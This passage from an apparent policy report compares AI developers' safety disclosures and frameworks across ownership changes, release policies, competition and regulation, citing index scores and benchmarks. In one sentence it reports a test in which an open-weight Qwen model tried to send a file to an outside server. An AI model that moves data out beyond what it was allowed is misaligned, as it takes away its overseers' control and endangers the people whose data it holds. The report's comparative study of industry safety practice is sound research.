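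The contrast suggests that Google discloses less about its open-weight models than about its closed ones, and that in this respect Gemma is more like a Chinese company's model than like Gemini. Gemma is a family of smaller models, though, so Google had fewer dangerous abilities to report. A fair comparison would need an open-weight and a closed model of similar capability, and only OpenAI's models come close to meeting that condition.

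Alibaba changed its policy on releasing weights between two flagship models with the same number of parameters. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the company launched Qwen3.8-Max as a service on 3 August 2026 and promised to release the weights the following week. In November it kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed. According to Stan, Alibaba filtered the training data and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

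These measures matter more when anyone can download the weights, so it would be odd to conclude that closing a model makes a company more careful. Alibaba had other reasons to act by November. In October the Canadian developer Cohere said that a smaller open-weight Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. China had also proposed its export controls on AI by then, and Moonshot had announced its own filtering.

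Researchers can get a larger sample by comparing models instead of companies. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) covers 72 models. The median violation rate was 23.7% for closed models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old closed model, had a rate of 93.3%, as bad as the worst open-weight models, so age matters as well as release mode. The benchmark also measures how models behave in one unusual job, which is weak evidence of how thoroughly their developers tested them.

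### Before and after a change of owner or policy

Following one company over time has similar advantages, provided that little else changes at the same moment. In practice, a lot usually does.

Meta appears to have become more careful after closing its flagship model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Meta released the open-weight Llama 4 without publicly assessing it against its own safety framework. Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026 and published a long report on it. The company had tested several versions, including one without trained refusals, and had run sensitive biology tests on isolated computers. Meta's Index score rose from 1.10 to 1.32.

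Mark Zuckerberg held most of Meta's votes throughout, so a change of owner cannot explain the improvement. Release policy might explain it, but Meta had also replaced its AI leadership, built a more capable model and become subject to California's disclosure law, which took effect three months before Muse Spark came out.

OpenAI completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Its Index score was 2.10 in July 2025, 2.31 in December 2025 and 2.28 in July 2026. Some of the rise may come from reviewers crediting the new legal form. In April 2025, before the conversion, OpenAI made its safety requirements depend on competitors' behaviour. Most of the evidence behind its fall from 49 to 35 in the transparency index also predates the conversion. Its most cautious known decision, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, came almost a year after the conversion. These measures do not show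 that the new structure changed OpenAI's conduct.

Z.ai went from private to public ownership when it listed in January 2026, between two editions of the Index. Its score fell by 0.24 points. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not change their ownership, so they can serve as a comparison group:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
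| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |

The comparison companies fell by 0.33 points on average, so Z.ai did 0.09 points better. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that Z.ai would have followed the same trend without its listing. There are only two comparison companies, and their changes differ by 0.44 points, so an effect of 0.09 is too small to distinguish from zero. Z.ai's later conduct is also mixed. It reported no outside tests of GLM-5, its first flagship after the listing, but in August it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks.

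xAI's score dropped by 0.52 in the same period, during which SpaceX took the company over. But Elon Musk controlled both companies, so the real decision-maker stayed the same, and xAI also stopped answering the survey.

A company's disclosure can change greatly without a comparable change in ownership. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's score in the transparency index fell from 60 to 31 while it continued to publish its flagship model's weights. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95. Mistral's fell from 55 to 18, partly because it stopped preparing its own report and the researchers had to rely on what they could find. Anthropic also stopped preparing a report but corresponded extensively with the researchers, and its score fell by only five points. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends largely on what each organisation chooses to do. Owners may influence those choices, but ownership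 that stayed the same cannot explain such large changes in a year.

### The case for and against each prediction

#### Profit makes developers careless

Supporters of this view can point to Anthropic and OpenAI, which lead the Index and have legal duties beyond shareholders' returns. They can add that investors reward speed, as when Z.ai's shares jumped after the launch of GLM-5.2, and that Alibaba's managers cared more about revenue from its service than its technical team did.

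However, Anthropic and OpenAI also have investors, and both made their safety promises conditional on rivals' behaviour, as Google DeepMind did. Google DeepMind ranks third despite belonging to a listed company, and IBM, also listed, has the highest transparency score on record. Among the developers without shareholders, TII has not published the framework it promised in Seoul, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has not published an assessment of its models against its own risk zones. Profit could still be a strong influence at the frontier, but no nonprofit or state-run developer competes there to allow a comparison.

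#### Competition makes developers cut corners

This view fits the retreat from pausing better than the others do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have different legal forms and owners, but all four weakened their promises within about a year. Some explicitly cited what competitors might do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

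Competition is much worse at explaining why companies differ. xAI and Anthropic are in the same race, yet their scores are two points apart. The three companies with the most to lose from a delay also publish the most about their tests. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos, and OpenAI went without a new flagship for a month or two. A leader may find such sacrifices easier than a company trying to catch up. If so, a company's position in the race would matter more than the fact that it is competing. But Meta improved its score while behind, so being behind does not always make a company less careful.

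#### Developers do what the law requires

The three Chinese companies provide the best evidence that ownership is a weak predictor of safety practice. Public shareholders own most of Alibaba, a hedge fund owns DeepSeek, and founders, state funds and private investors own Z.ai. Yet their December 2025 scores were within 0.14 points of one another. In the transparency index, Alibaba and DeepSeek received the same result on 88 of 100 indicators. They met an average of 29 indicators each, and if those had been distributed at random, their results would be expected to match on only about 59. All five American companies have a safety framework, which Californian law now requires of large developers, but none of the Chinese companies has one.

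Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Alibaba also matched xAI, an American company, on 84 indicators, because companies that disclose little tend to leave out the same things. By July 2026 the gap between the highest and lowest Chinese scores had grown to 0.41 without a comparable change in the law. The American companies published their first frameworks before California required them, and xAI still differs from Anthropic under that requirement.

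Mistral fits this view least well, since it is based in the European Union and came last. But the Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The next edition will therefore be a better test. If the law matters as much as this view implies, Mistral should have published at least a summary of a risk framework by then, even if its owners and its policy of releasing weights stay the same.
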